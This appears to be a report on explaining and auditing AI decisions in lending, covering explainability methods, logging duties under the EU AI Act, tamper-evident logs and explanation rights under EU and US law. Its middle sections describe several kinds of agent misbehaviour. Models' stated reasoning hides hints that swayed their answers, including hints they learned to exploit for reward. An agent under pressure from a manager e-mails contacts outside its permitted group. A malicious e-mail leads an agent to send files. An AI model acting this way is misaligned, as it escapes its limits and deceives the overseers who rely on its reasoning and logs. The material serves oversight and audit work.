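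Even an honest explanation may not help a loan applicant overturn a decision. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) imagine an applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a larger loan would improve her chances. This looks like a mistake and suggests that the model is inaccurate for some applications like hers, but it does not show that the model is wrong about her. They identify three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reverse a decision by its own standards: conflicting predictions about the applicant from equally good models, an error in her data that changed the outcome, and neglected information that would justify overruling the decision. Running SHAP or LIME again would not provide this evidence, so she would need rival models or better records.

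### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A lender that has to choose a method may want to know which one fits the law best. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The properties fall into three categories: faithfulness, robustness (which includes stability) and complexity. They then read the Act to decide which properties each of three sets of provisions requires:

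- Article 86, the right to an explanation
- Articles 13 and 14, on instructions for use and human oversight
- Article 11 and Annex IV, on technical documentation

A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. A method's score is the plain average of its weighted averages in each category. A method scores zero if it produces the wrong kind of explanation. LIME, for example, explains single decisions after they are made, so it scores zero for documentation that must describe the whole model beforehand.

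SHAP came first for all three sets of provisions, with 0.80, 0.84 and 0.76. For Article 86 its category scores were 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for complexity, which gives

(1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.80.

Next came Anchors, at 0.68, which looks for a short if-then rule that is enough to produce the decision.

The weights depend on the assumptions that the Act can be translated into these properties and that the three categories matter equally. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but this wording gives no basis for weighting sparsity as heavily as faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held, but they did not vary the equal weighting of the categories or the 1-to-5 ratings.

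The ratings are the weaker part. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues then revised each one based on the literature. They rated SHAP 4 for stability and LIME 1, but *Beyond single-model XAI* measured both as highly unstable on a neural network. If SHAP's stability rating were 1, its Article 86 score would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would rank first. The researchers present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance, and the scores are not reliable enough for more than that.

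### How often stated reasoning mentions the real influence

For the lender's agent, the easiest explanation to obtain is the language model's stated reasoning. To test whether such reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

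Early results varied widely. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, described the influence of such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which the rates were 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

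Young then ran a larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, and model size made little difference. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged an illicitly obtained answer key 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%.

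Reasoning models write a reasoning trace before the answer that the user sees. With a cruder keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A lender that stored only its agent's answers would lose most of this evidence.

These percentages depend partly on how faithfulness is measured. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39%, 59% and, in Young's test, 74.8%. Young attributes the gap between the lowest and highest figures to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied different classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. One accepted any text that matched certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three language models, which gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Another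 asked a single language model whether the answer depended on the hint, which gave the 69.7%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one and seventh under the other. A buyer should therefore compare two suppliers' faithfulness figures only if both used the same test.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' stated reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary benchmark questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. Training can worsen the problem. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less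 than 2% of the time.

### Model internals and stored reasoning

Analysis of a model's internals might reveal what its stated reasoning leaves out. In *probing*, an analyst trains a small classifier on the activity inside the network to test whether that activity contains a particular piece of information. Young cites research that probed for information about an answer's correctness that the stated reasoning did not contain, and suggests that such methods may detect unfaithful reasoning when the text alone is not enough. Young gives no success rate, so an overseer cannot tell from this suggestion how often the methods would work.

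Probing can show that information is present in the network but not that the answer depended on it. To show dependence, the analyst would have to alter the internal activity and see whether the answer changed. A probe may give the lender's investigator a useful lead, but the investigation should not depend on probing.

Stored reasoning is easier to obtain. If the lender's log contains the agent's reasoning with a time stamp, and nobody could have altered the log, then the log is good evidence that the model wrote those words at that time. It is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, because the stated reasoning may not match what produced the action.

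In Young's test, the reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in about 30% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. An investigator who finds no mention of a malicious e-mail in the agent's reasoning therefore cannot rule out the e-mail as a cause. Finding a mention would not prove that the e-mail was the cause either. For hints that cited an expert's opinion, Young found 883 cases that counted as faithful under the key-phrase classifier but not under the one that checked whether the answer depended on the hint, and only 2 cases where the reverse was true.

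The hint experiments test whether a hint influenced the model by comparing its behavior with and without the hint. An investigator can test the suspect e-mail in the same way, by replaying the agent's run without it. Because the agent's output varies from run to run, the investigator should replay the run several times with and without the e-mail. If the agent sends the files in most runs with the e-mail and in none without it, that is much better evidence of the cause than anything the agent wrote about its reasons.

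## Keeping logs that can answer later questions

An investigator can replay the agent's run only if the lender kept the e-mails, the agent's instructions, the results its tools returned and the version of the language model. Much of this cannot be recovered later, because customers' files change and suppliers retire old models. The lender therefore has to decide what to record before anyone asks a question, and the law dictates only a few of those choices.

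### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's basic rule on logs is Article 12. Its wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, is that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to any of these purposes:

- identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
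- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation

The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit-scoring models, so the provider has to work out which events are "relevant".

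Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*) requires the same of deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of the documentation those rules already require, so a bank may have to check those rules for its retention period.

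Six months is often too short a time to keep logs. An intruder may go unnoticed for longer than that, and a lender can't check whether its scores predicted defaults until some borrowers have defaulted.

Both duties also cover only logs the company controls. If the lender rents its scoring model as an online service and the supplier holds the logs, Article 26(6) does not require the lender to keep them. The supplier must keep them under Article 19, but the lender still has to answer the refused applicant. The lender's contract should therefore give it copies of the logs, or access to them for as long as it may need them.

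The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, including these logging duties, but did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The regulation that postponed the rules also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26. None of these requirements apply to the lender's e-mail agent, which is not high-risk, even though it is the system whose actions are hardest to reconstruct without a log.

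### Unfinished standards and older financial rules

Technical standards should eventually make Article 12 more specific. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026, as the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) shows. European bodies are also adopting it as a European standard, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from Germany's standards institute.

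Europe is writing its own standard, EN 18229-1, alongside the international one. BSI, the British standards body, released a draft for comment on 28 May 2026 as *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In early June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one its enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote. A company designing its logs could use the drafts as a guide, but neither standard was final at that point and the requirements could still change.

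PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports on a July 2026 panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers. The panel said that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor FINRA, which oversees US brokers, had set retention requirements specific to AI. It said that existing rules on supervision, communications and record-keeping generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. The panel's reading is not a ruling, but it is a sensible default. If a firm would have to keep an employee's letter to a customer, it should assume that it has to keep an AI agent's letter too.

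### What to record

The table lists what the lender should record for its scoring model and its agent.

| Record | Scoring model | Agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | The application number, on every score, letter and override | The same number, on every message, lookup and tool call | Someone can collect everything about one case |
| Model version | The model, its training data and the cut-off | The language model, its settings and its standing instructions | An explanation describes only one version, and a replay needs the same one |
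| Inputs | The values the model received and where they came from | All text the agent received, in order | Customer records change, and any text could contain a hostile instruction |
| Retrieved documents | Usually none | Each document's identifier, version and time of retrieval | An investigator can see what the agent had in front of it |
| Policy in force | The lending rules on that date | The rules for the task, with the dates they took effect and lapsed | A decision may follow a rule that no longer applies |
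| Tool calls | Queries to a credit bureau and the replies | Each call's contents, its result, and any refusal or error | They show what the agent did, whatever it wrote about it |
| Permissions | Who could change the model or the cut-off | Whose authority the agent used, what it covered, and when it began and ended | They show whether the agent was allowed to act and whether someone had widened its access |
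| Human interventions | Who reviewed or overrode the score, when and why | Who approved, redirected or stopped the agent | The model may not have made the final decision |

*Record-Keeping*, aai-institute's engineering guide to Article 12, recommends tracing a model's origins by giving each dataset an identifier and each training run a number. The lender can then identify which data produced the model that refused a particular applicant, which matters if some of that data later turns out to be wrong.

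It helps to log an entry before and after each tool call. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) recommends this based on a system of agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. If the system crashes during a call, the log shows that the call started but not that it finished. With only an entry at the end, there would be no record of the call, even though the tool might already have, for example, sent an e-mail.

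Their procedure stores a *hash* of each tool's inputs and outputs. A hash is a short code calculated from the data. The lender can later use it to confirm that a copy of an e-mail is the one the agent sent, but nobody can work out the e-mail from the hash. The lender must therefore also keep the contents, within the limits of privacy law.

A log is more useful if it records the result of each call as well as the request. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested an agent in a simulated firm. When the agent misspelled a field name in a search during a trial run, a fault in the simulation made the database ignore the filter and return every contact. In a log of requests alone, this would have looked like a careful, filtered search. At first, Voroshilov also counted e-mails blocked by a safeguard as sent, which reversed one of the study's findings. A log that marks each attempt as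 completed, refused or failed prevents that mistake.

Records of human involvement are often the least detailed. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person had authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who had delegated what to whom, or to oversight that nobody exercised. This is a demanding reading, since Article 12 mentions none of these things, but the advice is good because time stamps may be the only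 evidence that a member of staff approved a refusal after a two-second glance.

### Hash-chaining

A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it could have changed it after the event. *Hash-chaining* makes such changes detectable. It calculates a hash for each entry from that entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Changing any entry therefore changes every later hash.

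To see how this works, suppose a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The agent's log has three entries, written as numbers: 12 for an incoming e-mail, 40 for the number of files sent, and 5 for the end of the run. Starting from 0, the hashes are 12, 24 and 73. If someone later changes the 40 to a 4, the hashes become 12, 88 and 21, and the last one no longer matches the original. It would be easy to find other false entries that still lead to 73 with this toy function, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with a real one, such as SHA-256.

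The comparison works only if someone outside the lender holds a copy of the last hash. Otherwise the lender could change the entry, recalculate the chain and present 21 as the original result. It could also delete the final entry, since 12 and 24 would still form a valid chain. Depositing the latest hash with an outside party every hour would reveal either kind of tampering with entries made before the latest deposit.

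Even a chain with an outside deposit shows only that nobody has altered the entries since the deposit. It doesn't show that the entries were complete or correct to begin with. If the agent's software had never recorded that the agent sent the files, the entries would be 12 and 5, the hashes would be 12 and 89, and the chain would pass every check. If a fault had made the software record 4 files instead of 40, the chain would end in 21 and also pass.

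Designers can reduce the gaps by making logging part of the work. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a system for decisions such as appeals against a refusal to cover medical treatment. It splits the work into steps, such as retrieving evidence and checking it against rules, and adds each step's output to a SHA-256 hash chain as the step runs, so nobody has to assemble the record later from scattered prompts and outputs. But the steps consist largely of text from a language model, and chaining that text does not ensure that it accurately describes how the model reached its output.

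Guda and colleagues add a partial check on completeness by numbering the events within each case, so that a missing number reveals a lost entry. This check misses events that the system filed under the wrong case and events that never reached the log because a script called a tool directly. Guda and colleagues regard such bypasses as the main way their approach fails in practice. The lender could look for them by comparing the agent's log with another system's independent record, such as the mail server's list of sent messages.

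### When a record can settle a legal finding

Even a complete, unaltered log can leave a legal question open. The technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, July 2026) proposes a criterion for telling when this will happen. The criterion applies to yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company's systems.

A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question if some procedure could work out the correct answer from it alone, in every case the question covers. So if two different courses of events would leave identical records but require different answers, the record is not enough, and adding more entries of the same kind will not help.

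Janssen considers questions of the form "did an event of legal category C stand in relation R to another event?" and concludes that the record must contain both labels that assign events to the legal category, which Janssen calls "typing", and the relation itself, such as what came from what, who had authorised whom, or what was valid at the time. Without them, a record can give grounds for suspicion but cannot establish the finding.

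Janssen gives four examples, all of which could arise with the lender's agent:

- **Did protected data leave the company?** A plain log shows that the agent sent a file. The record also needs labels for the kind of data in the file and for whether the address was outside the company.
- **Could a person have intervened?** A plain log shows that the action went ahead. The record also needs to show who had the authority to stop it and how much time that person had.
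- **Was the agent's authority valid?** A plain log shows that the agent used its access. The record also needs to show when someone granted, limited or withdrew that access.
- **Did an information barrier hold?** A plain log shows who read and sent what. The record also needs to show whether the message drew on the restricted document.

The examples fit the criterion less neatly than Janssen suggests. By Janssen's own account, the question about protected data needs only extra labels, and the questions about intervention and authority need only extra relations. The criterion works better as a rule that the record must contain whichever labels and relations the answer depends on. This rule is close to a truism, but it is still useful to the lender. Before switching the agent on, the lender can write down the questions that a court or an investigator might ask and check whether events that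 lead to different answers would leave the same log.

The labels do not have to be in the log itself, since Janssen accepts any functionally equivalent form. If the log gives a file's number and a dated inventory shows that the file held customer data, the two together are enough.

Janssen applies the criterion to the AI Act and concludes that a plain log could satisfy Article 12 but still fail to support Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. A log that doesn't show whether anyone could have stepped in is not evidence that oversight was possible. Janssen does not claim that the Act requires any particular labels, and calls this reading of the two articles defensible but contestable.

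### The information-barrier example

Banks keep staff who know about unannounced deals apart from staff who trade shares, because trading on such information is usually illegal. Janssen imagines a firm with an AI agent on each side of this barrier. Agent A is allowed to read the deal room, which holds confidential documents about a planned takeover, and Agent B is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. Neither agent breaks a rule by doing its own job, and an access control that checks one action at a time will allow both agents' actions.

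Suppose the firm's log has two entries. At 10:02 agent A read a document in the deal room, and at 10:05 agent B sent a message to the trading desk. Agent A may have passed a summary to agent B, which put it in the message, or agent B may have been summarising the morning's newspapers. The log would have the same two entries in either case, so it cannot show whether information from the deal room crossed the barrier, even if it is hash-chained and the times are exact.

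A record that meets the criterion might contain these entries:

- 10:02: agent A reads document D, which has the label "restricted".
- 10:03: agent A writes note N, using D.
- 10:04: agent B reads N.
- 10:05: agent B sends message M, using N, to the trading desk, which has the label "unrestricted side".

Anyone can now follow the links from M back to D. This is *taint tracking*, which treats everything made from a restricted document as restricted. When the agents run on language models, it can restrict more than necessary. The record can show that agent B had the note among its inputs when it wrote the message, but agent B may have ignored the note. The links then show only that the information could have travelled this way, and someone still has to read the message to check whether it did.

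A stricter definition of the barrier, which security researchers call *noninterference*, requires that agent B's messages would have been the same whatever agent A had read. A log of a single run can't establish this, because the definition compares different runs. An investigator could test it roughly by replaying agent B's run with and without the note, as with the suspect e-mail.

### Limits of the criterion

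A record that meets the criterion is readable, but it may still be wrong. Janssen accepts that someone may have labelled a document wrongly, left out entries or acted in bad faith. Labelling is a particular weakness, because deciding whether a document contains inside information is a legal judgement, which a busy firm will probably leave to software.

Some routes also leave no link to record. Janssen's list includes information held inside a model, tools whose workings nobody can observe, summaries that lose track of their sources, and a person who reads something on one screen and types it into another. If an employee had passed the news from the deal room to agent B, the message would look innocent even in the fuller log.

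The criterion also does not cover judgements about a system's overall behaviour. Janssen excludes fairness, robustness and explainability because they are not findings about particular events. The criterion therefore gives little help to a supervisor who wants to know whether the scoring model is fit for use.

So far, the criterion is supported by argument rather than experiment. Janssen has designed a study in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would get a plain log, another the log with links showing what came from what, and the third a record with both links and legal labels. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record". If the panel with the plain log did as well on questions about relations as the panel with the full record, Janssen would accept that the criterion was false or trivial. In the July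 2026 version of the report, the study had no participants or results.

The study may be less informative than it seems. The plain log omits the relevant information by design, so it would be surprising if experts could recover it. A more useful experiment would give experts the logs that companies keep now, since Janssen concedes that the criterion would be trivial if those logs already contained the labels and links.

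### Failures in a deployment and a simulation

Guda and colleagues provide some evidence that real logs lack such links. In their identity-checking system, each tool kept logs that were good enough for finding bugs but did not include the case number that the company used for its decisions. So an auditor who started from a refused applicant's case could not reliably find the document searches and policy checks behind the refusal.

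The company solved this by adding the case number to every tool call. This took a lot of work, because the engineers had to change every existing tool to accept the number and pass it on, and then retest each one. Afterwards, internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of tool calls from the case number alone. Building the number into the tools from the beginning would have taken less work.

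Guda and colleagues also propose an automatic check that tries to rebuild the evidence for each case before the decision takes effect, and sends the case to a person if anything is missing. This finds a broken log while someone can still repair it. They prove that the check passes exactly the cases that meet their rules, provided that every tool and model call is logged, the entries contain every field the rules refer to, the permission and policy data are correct, and nobody can rewrite the log. A fully documented decision can pass the check and still be wrong.

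In the same deployment, the compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents' document store still supplied the old policy, so these applicants went through the check anyway. The system's own monitoring missed the problem, and internal auditors discovered it. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the cause. In one, the new policy had arrived but was waiting for a reviewer's approval. In the other, the company introduced the approval step only afterwards, as part of the remedy.

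If the delay was the cause, recording the policy version would not have exposed the error, because the log would have contained the latest approved version, which looks correct. The log lacked the date the compliance team replaced that version. Guda and colleagues suggest treating an update that has arrived but still awaits approval as a warning, and sending the affected cases to a person. Their account comes from people who worked on the system, and the audit records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

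Voroshilov's simulation shows what happens when a firm keeps only the finished work. The simulated firm was a Hong Kong asset management company with 38 staff and 415 invented contacts. An agent had to send quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main test, only 14 contacts were eligible. A simulated manager then sent the agent six messages complaining that it had reached too few people.

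When the agent's instructions did not include the three conditions, it e-mailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in the worst run it reached 220 people. When the instructions included the conditions, it did so in 4 of 15 runs. (The paper's summary gives 2, which is the figure for a test with three messages.) Yet in every run of both tests, the agent searched for people outside the permitted group.

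A compliance officer who read the e-mails one by one would have found no fault, because each was well written and had correct figures. The breach could be found only by comparing the people the agent was allowed to contact with the people it did contact, using its searches and the list of recipients. Voroshilov describes 219 ineligible contacts that the agent assembled and then discarded. In the simulated firm, these contacts appeared only in a transcript that nobody kept. If a regulator had asked what the agent did that quarter, the firm could have produced only the sent e-mails.

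The study covers one invented firm, and the missing transcript is part of the scenario. Voroshilov kept the logs, so the study could count the contacts. It tested one task, with only two runs on a second model, and Voroshilov sells advice on AI governance. The study therefore shows that such a gap can occur, but not how common it is.

Voroshilov's remedy is a ledger that records, at every step, both the group the agent was authorised to use and the group it used. The ledger did not change the agent's behaviour in the tests. In a real firm, it would record the searches that went beyond the authorised group and the times the agent refused under pressure.

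## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A good log lets the lender find out why it refused an applicant, but what the lender must tell her depends on the law. EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation of how an automated decision used her data, clear enough for her to contest the result. Under US credit law, the lender must state the main reasons for a refusal specifically and accurately, but need not explain how they counted against her.

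### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European judgment is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The operator got the rating from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells such assessments.

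CK relied on two provisions of the GDPR. Article 22 generally protects people from a company's fully automated decisions if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

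The operator, not D&B, had refused CK. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. A scoring company can therefore owe an explanation for another company's refusal.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain its logic to CK. D&B had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that D&B's explanation did not let CK understand how it had arrived at her score. D&B told her nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered the duty met. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court,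 which had to determine what D&B should hand over.

That court appointed an expert, who listed four items as the minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to add a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had given her showed a very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

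### What the Court of Justice required

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The Court reasoned mainly from the purpose of the right, since CK could not effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

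Two of the expert's four items looked like a formula and its workings, which paragraph 59 of the judgment covers. A company does not meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The paragraph does not forbid a company to disclose its formula. Under paragraph 61, a company must describe what it did so that the person can understand which of her data it used, even if its model is complicated.

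Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find that, for profiling like CK's, it is sufficiently clear to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court offered it as one possibility and left the finding to the Vienna court. A single counterfactual might also fall short of paragraph 61. If D&B told CK only that she would have passed with a different address, she would learn that it had used her address but not what other data it had used. A safer letter would list the data and then explain how changing the items that mattered would have affected the result.

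The Court set no rule for choosing among the many counterfactuals that may fit one refusal. Since the explanation is meant to let the person contest the decision, the letter should also mention things she cannot change, such as her sex, if they changed the outcome.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. The Court of Justice did not require this. She can check her personal data, but under the general right of access in Article 15(1), not under point (h). To address the contradiction between her good rating and the refusal, D&B must explain how the "actual" profiling reached its result and why this differed from the result it had reported to her. The explanation must therefore be faithful to the calculation D&B used, and a clear explanation of a different calculation would not count. However, CK has few means of her own for testing whether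 D&B's explanation is faithful.

### Contested secrets

The expert's list of other people's scores would have given CK such a means, but it raised privacy and trade secrecy problems. The Court of Justice held that a company that believes the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

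The Court reasoned that access must not harm the rights of others, but that protecting those rights must not lead to a refusal of all information. Someone has to weigh the competing rights in each case, and can do so properly only after seeing the material. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot fix the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance.

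A lender therefore needs a short letter for the applicant and a fuller file for an authority or court. The expert's list is a good guide to what the file should contain, though it would make a poor letter. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Vienna court still has to apply the ruling to CK's dispute, and the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

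### Article 86 and decisions taken by a person

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation in *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk. A person can require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similarly significant degree, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

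Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. A points table that staff wrote by hand probably falls outside it, because the Act's definition of an AI system requires some capacity to infer outputs. The GDPR has no such condition and covers any automated decision about a person that uses their data.

In CK's case, D&B owed the explanation because it had calculated the score. Article 86 would place the duty on the company that uses the system and takes the decision, which suggests the operator. The operator knows what rating it required but may not know how D&B arrived at CK's rating, so it would need a contract obliging D&B to help. It might also argue that it had bought a score and was not using D&B's system, and the article is unclear on this point.

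The main addition in Article 86 is coverage of decisions that a person makes using a system's output. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, while Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output". If a loan officer reads the model's score, genuinely weighs the case and refuses the loan, Article 22 does not apply, but Article 86 can. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. The article does not contain that word, so a smaller influence may be enough.

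To explain the system's role in such a case, the lender needs more than a model-level explanation. It also has to know whether the officer saw the score before forming a view, what else she considered and whether she had the authority to depart from it, which only records of the human review can show.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation, so the GDPR applies first to a wholly automated refusal. An article at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, limits its effect on loans further, because it entitles borrowers to an explanation when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person takes the decision. Article 86 adds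 more in recruitment.

BEUC wants official guidelines to make the right broader in practice. It argues that an explanation should enable people to recognise breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight or poor data, and then complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they think they owe no explanation. BEUC bases its reasoning on CK's case, where the purpose of the right determined its content. The analogy is reasonable, but Article 86 requires an explanation only of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Exposing badly validated training data would go well beyond that, and an authority with access to the technical documentation could find such faults more easily.

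### Whether Article 86 has effect before December 2027

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. That is the general starting date in the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which does not defer Article 86. Sozialministerium (2025), a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the same date before the EU postponed other provisions. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, also treats the provisions that were not postponed as applicable from that date.

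The right probably has no effect in practice before 2 December 2027. One reason is that it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify an Annex III system as high-risk are among the deferred provisions. A refused applicant could not settle the question by showing that Annex III lists her lender's system, because the classification rules also let providers treat some listed systems as not high-risk.

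Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), it applies "this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly on or after the deferred date of 2 December 2027. Operators include deployers, and the Act includes Article 86. Any system that helps to refuse someone before that date counts as an older system, and changes made before then don't bring it under the Act. Read literally, then, Article 111(2) means that no deployer owes anyone an Article 86 explanation until that date.

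The literal reading is open to challenge. Recital 39 of the regulation describes the grace period as extra time for providers, and mentions additional requirements and certification. A court might conclude that the grace period was meant to spare companies from redesigning their products, not to suspend an individual's right. The amending regulation does not address Article 86 directly.

If the literal reading is correct, a scoring model already in service could remain outside Article 86 even after 2027, as long as its design did not change significantly. So could new units of the same type and model. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, warns that this gives providers a reason to put systems on the market before the deadline. The paper opposed the whole amendment, but the incentive follows from the legal text.

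For now, a European applicant should base her request on the GDPR if the decision was automated or the score was decisive. A lender would still benefit from keeping the records that Article 86 calls for, because it may replace or redesign its model after the deadline and because the consumer credit directive calls for much of the same evidence.

### Specific reasons under US law

In the United States, the duty to explain a refused loan comes from general credit law, not from rules on AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them (12 CFR 1002.9). A statement that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the creditor's internal standards is not specific enough.

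The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

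The notice can be very short. A creditor may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short, and need not explain why a factor matters. The creditor must name a factor that was a principal reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear, as in the commentary's example, "age of automobile". CK would have learned less from such a notice than the Court of Justice required, because the creditor need not say how different data would have changed the result.

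In another respect the American duty is wider, because it applies whether or not the decision was automated. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. If the lender combined a score with human judgement, the reasons must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and rejection, and a person then rejects the application, the reasons must come from both stages.

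### The AI circulars and the 2026 amendments

The CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to AI. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, Circular 2022-03 dealt with creditors that use complex algorithms, including AI and machine learning, in any aspect of their credit decisions. The Bureau said that creditors using opaque models still had to give specific reasons.

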